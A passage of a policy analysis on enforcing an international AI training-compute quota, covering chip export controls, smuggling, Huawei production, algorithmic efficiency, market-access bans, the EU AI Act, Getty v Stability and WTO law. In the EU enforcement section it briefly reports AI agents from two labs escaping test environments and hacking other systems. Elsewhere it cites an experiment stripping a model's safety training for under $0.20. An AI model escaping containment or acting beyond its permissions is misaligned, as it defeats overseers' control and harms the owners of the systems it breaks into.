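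The most important detail for a quota may be that qualifying buyers and users headquartered in the United States don't need the new licences for those five countries, although exporters have to report the transactions. This exemption is reasonable if the concern is China. Under a US quota, however, American developers would be the ones with a reason to train abroad, and the exemption would let them equip a data centre in Malaysia to do it. To prevent this, the quota would have to cover their foreign training, or the export rules would have to treat them like anyone else.

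MIRI's Article VI would by default let non-members rent chips located in member states, with inspectors checking that nobody used them for prohibited training. Members could go further and ban these rentals, or also cut off non-members' access to AI models. Monitored rental has an advantage over a complete ban because it gives non-members computing power for ordinary purposes and keeps the chips where members can switch them off.

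### Controls on models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls from chips to finished AI systems. It ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States, reportedly because the models were good at finding flaws in software. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and government agencies in allied countries lost access without warning.

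Such an order does not directly restrict training outside the regime. It would strengthen reverse leakage by slowing followers that learn by distilling the restricted models. But it also shows other governments that they can lose access within days, which gives them a reason to pay for models of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski consider national control over running models feasible for most states, but not training at the leaders' pace. They put the combined American and Chinese share of frontier computing power at about 90%. If they are right, the order would mostly increase spending on smaller or borrowed models and lead to little new frontier training.

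The Diffusion Rule restricted exports of the most advanced trained weights but exempted any that a developer had published. CSIS thought this would push countries in the middle group towards open-weight models, with China as the main supplier. The November 2026 rule removed the control on weights, so there is no record of how it would have worked. Weights are also much harder to withhold than chips, since a thief needs only one copy.

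### What non-members would still have

Denying chips to a non-member affects only future deliveries. The country would keep the chips it had already installed, and might add to them by renting or smuggling chips or making its own. Most published estimates are for China, the hardest case.

ChinaTalk's central estimate is that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents of installed chips. A tenth of them, working together in one cluster, would complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 100 days. If China refused to join the regime, stopping new chip sales could not prevent it from doing runs on that scale.

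Chinese developers rented about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, but that estimate predates the November rule. BIS may refuse many of the licences, so the developers could lose most of this capacity within months. Members could cut off this source fastest because someone else owns the hardware.

**Smuggled chips.** Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about 1.1 million H100s. The computing power would be perhaps twice that if most of the chips are newer. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a much lower estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

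If ChinaTalk and Nanos and colleagues are both right, smuggled hardware provides at least a third of China's computing power. Enforcement remains difficult because the chips often pass through third countries. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports suspicions that the Singapore company Megaspeed International diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China.

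**Domestic production.** Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. A 910C has roughly 80% of an H100's peak speed, so the plan amounts to about 480,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of ChinaTalk's total for China. Actual output may have been quite different.

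Huawei has since introduced the Ascend 950. At the 8-bit precision that many developers now use, its published speed is about half that of an H100. In December 2026 DeepSeek said these chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Each Huawei chip that answers users can free an Nvidia chip for training, so domestic chips can increase the amount of training even before developers train models on them.

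Other non-members have far fewer options. No country outside the existing supply chain and China makes competitive AI chips in quantity, so a non-member such as Brazil would depend on the hardware it already had. If a country started with a million H100-equivalents and a fifth of its stock went out of service each year, it would have 800,000 left after the first year.

| New chips each year (H100-equivalents) | Stock after 3 years | Stock after 5 years |
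|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | 330,000 |
| 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 500,000 | 1,730,000 | 2,010,000 |

Without new chips, the country loses two-thirds of its capacity during a five-year agreement. But a fairly modest supply of 200,000 chips a year, from its own factories or smugglers, would keep its stock constant. Export controls therefore weaken a non-member over time only if they also stop most of its replacement chips.

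### Does denial build a rival industry?

Critics argue that export controls defeat themselves because a country that cannot buy chips will learn to make them. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 controls as a bet that time and innovation favour the United States while China tries to speed up its replacement of American technology.

Some evidence supports the critics. The 2022 controls were meant to keep Chinese factories from making logic chips more advanced than the 14–16 nanometre generation, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC. Tencent is considering a partial switch to Chinese suppliers, and DeepSeek has adapted a major model to Huawei hardware. These companies would have less reason to turn to Chinese chips if they could buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted.

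Denying chips to every non-member might provoke a wider reaction. The Carnegie Endowment argues that countries with no other reliable source would have a strong incentive to support Chinese chipmaking. It adds that if Washington restricted its allies too, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment, or might even loosen them. CSIS expects some countries to build modest AI industries that depend on neither the United States nor China.

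China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before the controls began in 2022, so they cannot have caused all of its progress. Crediting them with every new Chinese factory is the same mistake as counting all growth abroad as leakage, because both ignore what would have happened anyway. The controls also hold back China's chip industry. Its factories cannot buy EUV machines, and foreign companies dominate the market for the memory that AI chips need. Four years after the first controls, Chinese suppliers still cannot meet domestic demand.

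The alternative is to keep selling chips that are good but not the best. According to Fudan University, a complete cut-off could speed up domestic replacement, whereas limited sales may keep foreign buyers behind for the long term. These sales weaken a quota now, because a non-member can train on every H200 it buys. The benefit, a smaller rival chip industry, would come years later and may not come at all, because a government that fears another cut-off will keep subsidising its chipmakers even if it can buy foreign chips today.

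This matters more the faster the rival industry grows. If China started from Huawei's planned 480,000 H100-equivalents a year and raised output by 30% annually, it would make about 4.3 million over five years. If output doubled each year, it would make nearly 15 million, not far below Stanford HAI's estimate of world capacity in 2026. Both growth rates are invented, but the gap between them explains MIRI's greater caution about chipmaking equipment. In a five-year agreement, members might well accept some stimulus to Chinese chipmaking in exchange for making chips scarcer immediately. In a plan that lasts until 2040, controls on lithography and memory would matter more than controls on finished chips.

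### What better algorithms do to a chip shortage

The second objection is that developers need less and less compute for the same result, so a limit on chips becomes less effective even if nobody evades it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined results from many tests, found faster progress, though its findings were broadly consistent with such estimates.

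If the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. The table applies different rates to two cases. The middle column gives the time until a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4, which used 500 times as much compute. The last column gives the earliest date by which a developer with 10,000 chips could match what a 10^27 FLOP run would produce today.

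| Compute needed halves every | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches Grok 4 | Years for 10,000 chips to match a 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 months | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 months | 10.5 | 4.3 |
| Never | Never | 7.9 |

The developer with 10,000 chips does best by waiting before it starts training. At the eight-month rate, it would wait two years for better algorithms and then train for one year. Having a tenth as many chips as a rival with 100,000 therefore delays it by about two years instead of seven.

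One reply to this objection is that the historical rate may overstate what a small developer can expect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the innovations from the same period and found that most of the measured gain came from replacing an older network design with the transformer. The transformer's advantage also grows with scale, so progress for small models was far slower than the historical rate suggests. Everyone has now made that switch, and nobody knows whether another change will bring as large a gain.

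*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a different reply. Better algorithms let more developers reach a given capability, but they also let the developers with the most compute go further. These leaders would usually discover a dangerous capability first and have some time to prepare defences. This argument assumes that the leaders are free to use their compute. A quota removes that freedom, so an outsider with more chips than the quota allows might discover the capability first.

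Progress in algorithms also depends on compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. A quota that restricted experiments would slow that progress, while a limit on large training runs alone might speed it up by making efficiency more valuable. MIRI proposes prohibiting the research itself, but research would be harder to monitor than chips, and the prohibition would not bind non-members.

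Members could also lower the limit each year to keep the permitted capability constant. At the eight-month rate, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP after a little over two years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI would allow outside monitored facilities, would take five years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP but only six months for one of 10^23. The threshold for monitoring hardware would therefore have to fall as well, and inspectors would eventually have to check machines owned by small companies and university departments.

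Alibaba's Qwen model nearly matched Grok 4 with a hundredth of the compute, which suggests that the objection is serious, although some of that efficiency may come from distillation. Denying chips to a country that starts with few probably delays it by years, but the controls become less effective over time, and a regime that relied on them would need some other protection by the time they stopped working.

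### With and without the United States and China

How well members could withhold chips depends mainly on whether they include both the United States and China. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share of computing power.

| Regime | Computing power outside if all other countries join | Computing power outside if none of them joins |
|---|---|---|
| Both the United States and China | 0% | 18% |
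| The United States without China | 10% | 28% |
| China without the United States | 72% | 90% |

If the United States and China both joined, non-members would have almost no source of new chips, because American law applies to the established supply chain and China has the only substantial alternative. The 18% of chips already in other countries, about 3 million H100-equivalents, would still be a problem for the first few years. A country that gathered a tenth of them in one cluster could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in three months. After those first few years, its stock would shrink for lack of replacements.

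China's membership would also mean reversing American export policy. Under Article VI, members normally approve chip sales to one another, so Chinese companies could buy chips that the United States now withholds and use them in monitored data centres. Politicians who support the present controls to protect an American lead would have to give up that goal. Proposals such as Chips for Peace make this exchange of chips for restraint the basis of membership.

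A regime without the United States would have very little power over chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in theory refuse to supply American companies, but Taiwan depends on American military support, and the foreign direct product rule gives Washington ways to retaliate. Even a complete embargo would leave American developers with most of the world's existing AI chips and several years to use them.

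A regime led by the United States without China is closest to what the current controls could support. It could keep new Nvidia chips scarce in China and make computing hard to rent, but it could not remove the chips already there or close Huawei's factories. China could also supply other non-members once it had chips to spare. How long the regime held China back would depend mainly on how long Chinese factories went without EUV machines and enough high-bandwidth memory. To restrict both, the United States would need continued cooperation from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies would be giving up Chinese sales for as long as the quota lasted.

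## Refusing market access to models trained outside the quota

Besides using export controls to restrict what non-members can buy, members can restrict what non-members sell. Under a market-access condition, a company may sell or use a model in a member state only if the model's training met stated requirements. A border charge lets a foreign developer pay to exceed the limit, whereas a market-access condition excludes its model, so the condition also works with a quota that forbids large training runs instead of pricing them.

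### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe such a scheme in detail. It has four parts:

1. A new International AI Organization sets minimum standards. It certifies states that have written the standards into law and can enforce them, but it does not certify companies or projects.
2. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. The ban covers AI that a company used to develop a product as well as AI inside the product.
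3. Certified states refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified states.
4. In a stronger version of the scheme, the organisation certifies a state only if that state has enacted both bans in its own law.

The proposal borrows from shipping, international rules against money laundering and, above all, civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and audits how well each government supervises its airlines. The American aviation regulator checks foreign governments against the same standards. It can bar a country's airlines if the government falls short, so even a well-run airline can lose access because its government supervises airlines poorly.

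The standards Trager and colleagues sketch would require licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, for companies that use a lot of compute and for data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. They did not propose a quota, but a quota regime could add a limit on training compute to these standards. Certified states would then bar any model whose developer had moved the training run to an uncertified state.

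Certifying states has a practical advantage over a border charge because officials need to know where a company trained a model, but not how much compute it used, which is much harder to verify from abroad. Each certified state's own regulator inspects the developers there, so they don't have to show their methods to an international body. Small states without a regulator could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them.

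### Making enforcement the default

Governments often fail to enforce treaties because punishing a violator is expensive and every country shares the benefits. The fourth part of the scheme is meant to reverse these incentives.

Suppose ten states have joined. A member that bars AI products from an uncertified country loses $1 billion a year because its businesses have to use more expensive or worse products. Its ban lowers the risk for all ten members, a benefit worth $0.2 billion a year to each. The group gains $2 billion from a ban that costs $1 billion, but the member that imposes it has a net loss of $0.8 billion, so every member would prefer to leave the bans to the others.

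Under the fourth part, a member that drops its ban loses its certificate, and the other nine close their markets to its AI products. If each of those markets is worth $0.5 billion to it, dropping the ban costs $4.5 billion and saves $0.8 billion. It will keep the ban as long as at least two other members keep theirs. The need to act together, which normally makes it hard for countries to start enforcing, would here make it hard for them to stop.

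Trager and colleagues acknowledge the scheme's main weakness, which follows from the same arithmetic. If one large member accounts for $4 billion of the $4.5 billion penalty, its departure leaves only $0.5 billion. That is less than the $0.8 billion a member saves by dropping its ban, so the others may leave too. Trager and colleagues expect the scheme to fall back to the weaker version in that case, if it survives at all. They think the stronger version would also take more political will to launch.

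Their evidence that trade penalties work is encouraging but indirect. They cite a 2022 review of international treaties, which found that most had failed to produce their intended effects and that those with trade or finance provisions were the most likely to succeed. They also report that compliance with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations on money laundering rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they concede that the effect on laundering itself is hard to assess. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers, but better aircraft must account for much of the decline.

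Aviation is also an easier case because an airline has to land in the country that sets the rules, while a model can reach users there without anyone at the border seeing it.

### What the EU already requires of foreign developers

The European Union's AI Act is the closest existing law to a market-access condition. It covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and generally requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The Act also covers some AI systems that run abroad if people in the EU use their output, so a European company cannot avoid the rules just by sending the work to a foreign contractor.

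The duties depend partly on training compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and poses systemic risk. Commission guidelines use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Providers above the higher threshold must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, but they may train models of any size.

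The Act comes closest to regulating foreign training in its copyright rules. Providers need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and recital 106 applies this duty regardless of where the training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU market by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* calls this a "market access" approach. The same reasoning could support applying a compute quota to models trained abroad. But a recital only guides the interpretation of a law, and it is unclear how far this one can extend EU copyright rules to copying that happened outside the EU.

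The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first known uses concern safety incidents. Euronews reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Agents from both companies had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act also gives the Commission little power over a foreign training run before the developer releases the model.

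### Getty Images v Stability AI

The UK has no comparable AI law, but a copyright claim there depended on where a model was trained. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the developer Stability AI in 2023 for using its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself by the end of the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. According to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Stability had probably trained the model in the United States.

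Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an infringing copy. In November 2025 the High Court made three findings on this claim:

- A model counts as an "article" under British copyright law, even though it is intangible.
- Offering the weights for download in the UK, where people then downloaded them, amounts to importing that article.
- Stable Diffusion was nevertheless not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store Getty's pictures.

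Getty therefore lost the claim but won a limited one over trade marks. A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* concludes that British copyright law does not apply to a model trained abroad that neither stores nor reproduces protected works. Paul Weiss adds that developers could avoid the main form of infringement by training in another country.

In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge said that no court had previously considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model. She gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Getty was due to argue the appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* notes that a German court had reached a different result in a case against OpenAI because it found that the model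 had retained song lyrics.

For a quota, the court's finding about importation matters more than the outcome of the case. If downloading weights can count as importing an article, a legislature could probably write an import ban that covers weights. The ban would have to define the forbidden article by its history, such as "a model trained in an uncertified state", because the file may show no trace of the violation. But the court was interpreting a copyright statute, so other laws would need their own definition.

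British ministers have considered a similar rule for copyright. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects permissive copyright law, among other factors, to attract model development, but it does not measure how much training has moved. The most popular option in the government's consultation would have required licences for all AI training, including training abroad. Wiggin reports that 81% of respondents supported it, though many of these were creators who used template letters. The government decided not to change the law on foreign-trained models while the Getty appeal was pending.

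Its impact assessment also raised the possibility that foreign developers would leave the UK if licences cost more than the market was worth, according to EM Law (2026). A country that threatens to exclude a developer has to be prepared for the developer to leave the market.

### How much revenue exclusion puts at risk

In the earlier relocation example, training abroad would gain a developer $6 billion and cost it $3 billion, so the developer stays if its expected loss from exclusion exceeds $3 billion. That expected loss depends on how much the developer earns in member states.

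Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 49% of its 2024 revenue in the United States and 29% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to its annual report. This is a rough guide to how an American technology company's revenue divides between regions, but most of Alphabet's revenue came from advertising, so the split for AI alone may differ. The table applies these regional shares to a hypothetical developer with revenue of $30 billion a year. The last row adds a medium-sized country with an assumed share of 3%.

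| Markets that exclude the developer | Share of revenue | Revenue at stake | Chance of exclusion that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Europe, Middle East and Africa | 78% | $23.4 billion | 13% |
| United States alone | 49% | $14.7 billion | 20% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 29% | $8.7 billion | 34% |
| One medium-sized country | 3% | $0.9 billion | None is enough |

A ban by the United States or by most of Europe would seriously threaten this developer, while a ban by one medium-sized country would not stop it from moving its training abroad. China's membership would add little to the threat against American developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there, but it would matter a great deal to Chinese developers considering moving a run abroad.

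A developer that already works in a non-member state has no moving costs, so it only has to weigh the gain from a larger run against the sales it might lose. MiniMax, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation, reported in its share prospectus that it earned just under $40 million outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, which was over 70% of its revenue. At the earlier price of $3 an hour for an H100, that amount would rent the chips for less than a fifth of a unit of training.

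MiniMax was growing fast, so the threat of losing member markets would become stronger each year. Because a young company's investors care mostly about what it might earn later, losing those markets for good would cost MiniMax more than one year's sales suggest, unless its investors expected the larger model to bring in more elsewhere or the ban to be short-lived.

These calculations assume that a ban takes away all the developer's revenue in the excluded markets. The ban's effect also depends on how much of the dangerous training relies on such revenue.

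### Open-weight models

A foreign developer that gives its weights away may have no sales in member states to lose to a ban, but its model still competes with members' models.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, doubts that any one country can contain such models. Model files are easy to copy, and by 2025 the sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions on home computers, where no cloud company can see them. He expects restrictions to push users towards foreign providers and informal channels that regulators can't audit.

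His evidence for this includes a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, which found that 69% of their organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This suggests that bans on use may be widely broken, but the survey doesn't separate suspected use from known use, and the employees were breaking company rules, which usually carry mild penalties.

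Italy has already tried to exclude an open-weight developer. In January 2025 its data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek-R1 from Hugging Face or use the model through another company's service. That did not defeat the order's purpose, which was to protect privacy, but regulators enforcing a compute quota would want to prevent such use.

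Members could apply the ban to companies in their territory. A bank or cloud provider has offices and assets that a regulator can reach, and few would risk a large fine to use a free model. European rules already work partly this way. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that builds a foreign model into a product for the EU market takes over the provider's duties if the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution.

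The size of the best open models also makes a ban easier to enforce. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 670 gigabytes of memory at 8-bit precision, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people who want to use such a model need a data centre to run it, and members can inspect data centres. The compressed and distilled versions that fit on a home computer are less capable.

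Banning companies from using a forbidden model would probably prevent most open commercial use of it in member states. The ban would do little to stop criminals or discourage the developer. Some developers publish weights to build their reputation, influence technical standards or sell related services at home, and they keep those benefits when a foreign market closes.

A company could also modify a forbidden model cheaply and give it a new name. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The EU guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only when the change is significant, and the usual threshold is one-third of the original model's training compute. Like a border charge, a market-access condition would have to cover every later version of the original model.

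Gomes would put the safeguards in the hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running and block large unapproved workloads. This would let people use open models under supervision, but it needs new chips, and the existing ones would remain in use for years.

### Models that never reach a member's market

Some developers don't want to sell the large model, and might instead use it only for their own research or sell its answers to a few domestic clients. The AI Act largely does not cover such models. Under Recital 97, the Act's duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal uses that affect nobody's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others.

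Developers can also cause leakage by training separate models for separate markets. Suppose one of the four licensed developers in the running example trains a 6-unit model at home, as the quota allows, and sells it in member states. Its foreign affiliate trains a 10-unit model in a non-member state and sells it everywhere else. That adds 10 units of leakage, although the developer has kept to its quota at home. Trager and colleagues' scheme would bar the large model from member states but admit the small one, unless the developer had used the large model to make the small one.

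Members could close both gaps by letting a developer sell in member states only if no company in its group had exceeded the limit anywhere in the world. In the example, the developer would then risk all its sales in member states, including those of the 6-unit model, by carrying out the 10-unit run. Regulators would have to look through shell companies and joint ventures, much as the American rule of November 2026 on rented chips does. The condition would have no effect on a company that sells nothing in member states.

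State-funded developers, such as military laboratories, often belong to that last group, and their governments can replace any income they lose to a ban. Certifying states rather than companies gives members some influence even in these cases, because if a government lets its laboratory exceed the limit, all the country's other AI companies could lose access. If those companies earned $8 billion a year in member states, they would have good reason to lobby against the laboratory's plans.

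But Trager and colleagues confine their scheme to civilian AI. They exclude anything built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence, because they expect military agreements to take longer and the serious risks to appear first in the private sector. The AI Act has a similar exclusion for military and national-security uses. A government could therefore have its army carry out a forbidden training run and still keep its certificate. Extending certification to military training would close this loophole, but it would require inspections that governments have much stronger reasons to refuse.

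### Goods made with AI

The import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues also applies to goods that contain no AI but were developed using a model from an uncertified state. This would capture work done with a model abroad, which a border charge does not cover, but customs officers would have to ask about the design history of almost every import.

Trager and colleagues cite the certificates that track timber from the forest to the shop, and new standards that record the history of digital files. Those systems track objects that change hands. A drug molecule is the same whether a chemist or a model thought of it, and a certificate would not record that an engineer asked a foreign model for advice before writing the design herself.

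The United States already bans some imports because of how they were made, even though this can't be seen in the goods themselves. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, customs officers have since 2022 presumed that any goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour, and they stop those goods unless the importer can prove otherwise. A similar presumption for AI would spare officials from having to prove how a company trained its model.

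However, an importer can often show that its cotton came from outside Xinjiang. Proving that nobody in a company used a certain model is much harder. If the presumption applied to all products from an uncertified state, it would in effect be a general trade embargo, with economic costs far beyond the AI industry. Members could limit it to a short list of products in which AI plays a large part, such as software, chip designs and new drugs, and rely on signed declarations with heavy penalties for lying. Enforcement would then depend largely on whistleblowers. Such a ban would not cover most goods made with AI, but it might still catch the most valuable uses.

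### Whether trade law allows it

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit how members may treat one another's products. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. A customer who uses a model over the internet is probably buying a service. Whether downloaded weights are a good or a service is unsettled. Trager and colleagues note a debate over whether trade law applies to AI at all, but they assume that it does, in line with earlier rulings on new technologies.

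All the measures against leakage raise questions under these rules.

| Measure | Likely objection | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI services from non-members | Discrimination between countries, or a broken promise to open the market | Protection of life and health, or security |
| Ban on goods made with non-members' AI | Import ban that depends on the country of origin | The same |
| Border charge on training compute | Heavier burden on foreign developers than on domestic ones | Domestic developers pay the same for allowances |
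| Free allowances | Subsidy that harms foreign producers | The WTO's subsidy rules cover goods, and most AI sales are services |
| Chip export controls | General prohibition of export bans | Security |

A ban on services can break WTO rules even if it treats domestic and foreign companies alike. When Antigua challenged American laws against online gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that a complete ban on remote supply amounted to a quota of zero. The United States had promised to open that part of its market, perhaps without meaning to. Many countries have made similar promises for computer services, so a ban on foreign AI services would probably have to qualify for one of the exceptions to the rules.

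**Discrimination and production methods.** Trade rules generally forbid a country to treat similar products differently because of where they come from. Whether it may do so because of how they were made has long been disputed. In 1991 a trade panel ruled against an American ban on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins, partly because the fishing method did not change the tuna, but governments never formally adopted the panel's report. The argument for different treatment is somewhat stronger for AI, because more training compute usually makes a model more capable, so the production method does affect the product. But a complainant would surely point to efficient models such as Alibaba's Qwen as evidence that capability does not depend on compute alone.

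The most relevant precedent is a United States ban in the 1990s on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted in 1998 that such a measure could fall within an exception for conservation, but ruled against the way the United States had applied it. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the country was uncertified, and negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. After it made the rules more flexible and negotiated with the rest, the Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001.

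A scheme that certifies states has the same weakness as the first American ban. It would exclude even a developer that had stayed within the limit if its government had not joined. Members could reduce the legal risk by admitting individual companies from uncertified states after an inspection, but that would weaken the pressure on governments, which is the purpose of certifying states.

The WTO exceptions for life and health require that a measure be necessary. According to Trager and colleagues, WTO panels consider the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They conclude that import and export controls would probably pass this test if the controls followed agreed international standards and were effective against the risks of AI.

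Their analysis is convincing on the first point, since panels have treated the protection of human life as an aim of the highest importance. The second is harder, because a complainant could argue that the ban misses open-weight models, internal use and military laboratories, and so contributes little to safety. The complainant could also propose alternatives, such as safety tests for each imported model or inspections of individual companies. According to their analysis, the second and fourth points would depend on the design of the controls.

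**International standards.** The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade favours national rules that follow international standards, and Trager and colleagues suggest that the new organisation they propose could set those standards. The agreement covers only goods, so it would not help with a model that customers use over the internet.

Who can join the organisation also matters. Lancieri thinks that competition over AI rules may lead to clubs of countries with similar interests, and a quota regime would probably begin as such a club. In a later tuna case, in 2012, the Appellate Body refused to accept a standard as international because countries could join the body that set it only by invitation. A small founding group should therefore let any WTO member join on the same terms.

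**Security exceptions.** GATT and GATS both allow a government to take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government decides for itself when this applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019, a panel accepted Russia's defence in a dispute with Ukraine only after checking that an emergency existed, and in 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

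Chip controls fit the WTO's national security exceptions fairly well if their purpose is to keep hardware from a rival's armed forces. China complained to the WTO about the American controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle questions of national security. A quota meant to prevent AI accidents fits less well, because a risk that builds over years may not count as an emergency between states. Quota members would have a better case under the exceptions for life and health, at least until relations with a non-member became openly hostile.

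The EU's carbon border charge will probably provide the first useful rulings on a payment based on how a foreign product was made. Russia opened a WTO dispute over it in May 2025 and also challenged related parts of the European carbon market. No panel has ruled on the charge yet. India has criticised it as a trade barrier. A decision in the EU's favour would only partly support an AI border charge, since the EU's charge applies to physical goods.

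Since 1998, WTO members have repeatedly promised not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions. Their 2024 decision extended the promise until the next ministerial conference or March 31, 2026, whichever came first, and that extension has expired. Many trade agreements, including the CPTPP among Pacific countries, contain the same promise without an expiry date. Governments disagree about whether "transmissions" include the content that customers receive.

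The promise would affect a border charge on AI if the charge were a customs duty. Members could avoid most of the problem by charging every company that sells a model in their territory and letting domestic developers count their allowances as payment. The promise does not affect a ban, because a ban is not a duty.

Even a clear violation might have few legal consequences for some time. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments and left it with too few judges. A government that loses before a panel can therefore block the ruling by appealing, unless it has joined the alternative appeal system that the EU, China and others have set up. A non-member that lost its AI exports would be more likely to retaliate with tariffs or restrictions on minerals and other supplies. Members would have to weigh that risk however a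 panel might rule.

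## Why states would join, stay out or leave

Chip embargoes and market bans limit what non-members can train and sell. They can also lead non-members to join, which reduces leakage more directly because each new member leaves one fewer country for training to move to. But a state gives up benefits when it limits its own training, and it may do better by leaving that to others.

### The free-rider problem

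A state that restrains its AI developers bears the whole cost, while other countries get most of the extra safety. A state that stays out of the regime still benefits from the members' restraint and can also take business from their developers. Economists call this free-riding. The table gives invented figures for a medium-sized country.

| $ billion a year | Join | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety from other states' restraint | 10 | 10 |
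| Extra safety from its own restraint | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of its own restraint | −3 | 0 |
| Business won from restricted rivals | 0 | 2 |
| Total without penalties or benefits | 8 | 12 |
| Penalty for non-members | 0 | −3 |
| Benefits for members | 2 | 0 |
| Total with both | 10 | 9 |

Without penalties or benefits, the country stays out, even if its restraint would be worth far more than $3 billion to the rest of the world. It would still be better off outside with only the penalty (9 to 8) or only the benefits (12 to 10), but with both it would be better off joining.

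The calculation changes if a single outsider can cause the catastrophe. Suppose each country gets the full $11 billion of safety only if every country restrains itself. If all the others have joined, the last country gets $8 billion by joining and $2 billion by staying out, so it has reason to join even without a penalty. If even one other country is certain to stay out, joining costs $3 billion and achieves nothing. Each government's choice depends on how confident it is that the others will join and on whether it believes in the danger, since a government that trusts its own developers to be careful will see little value in restraining them.

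### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) looked for a climate agreement that states would join out of self-interest. In his simplest model, the efficient carbon price equals the global damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. A country acting alone considers only its own damage, so it charges a fraction of that price equal to its share of the world economy. If there were ten countries of equal size, each would charge a tenth of the efficient price. With countries' actual sizes, the average is about 12% of the efficient price.

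Agreements without penalties hardly improve on this. A larger group agrees on a higher price because it counts the damage to more countries, but the higher price means each member gains more by leaving. In the model, only groups of two or three are stable when all countries are identical.

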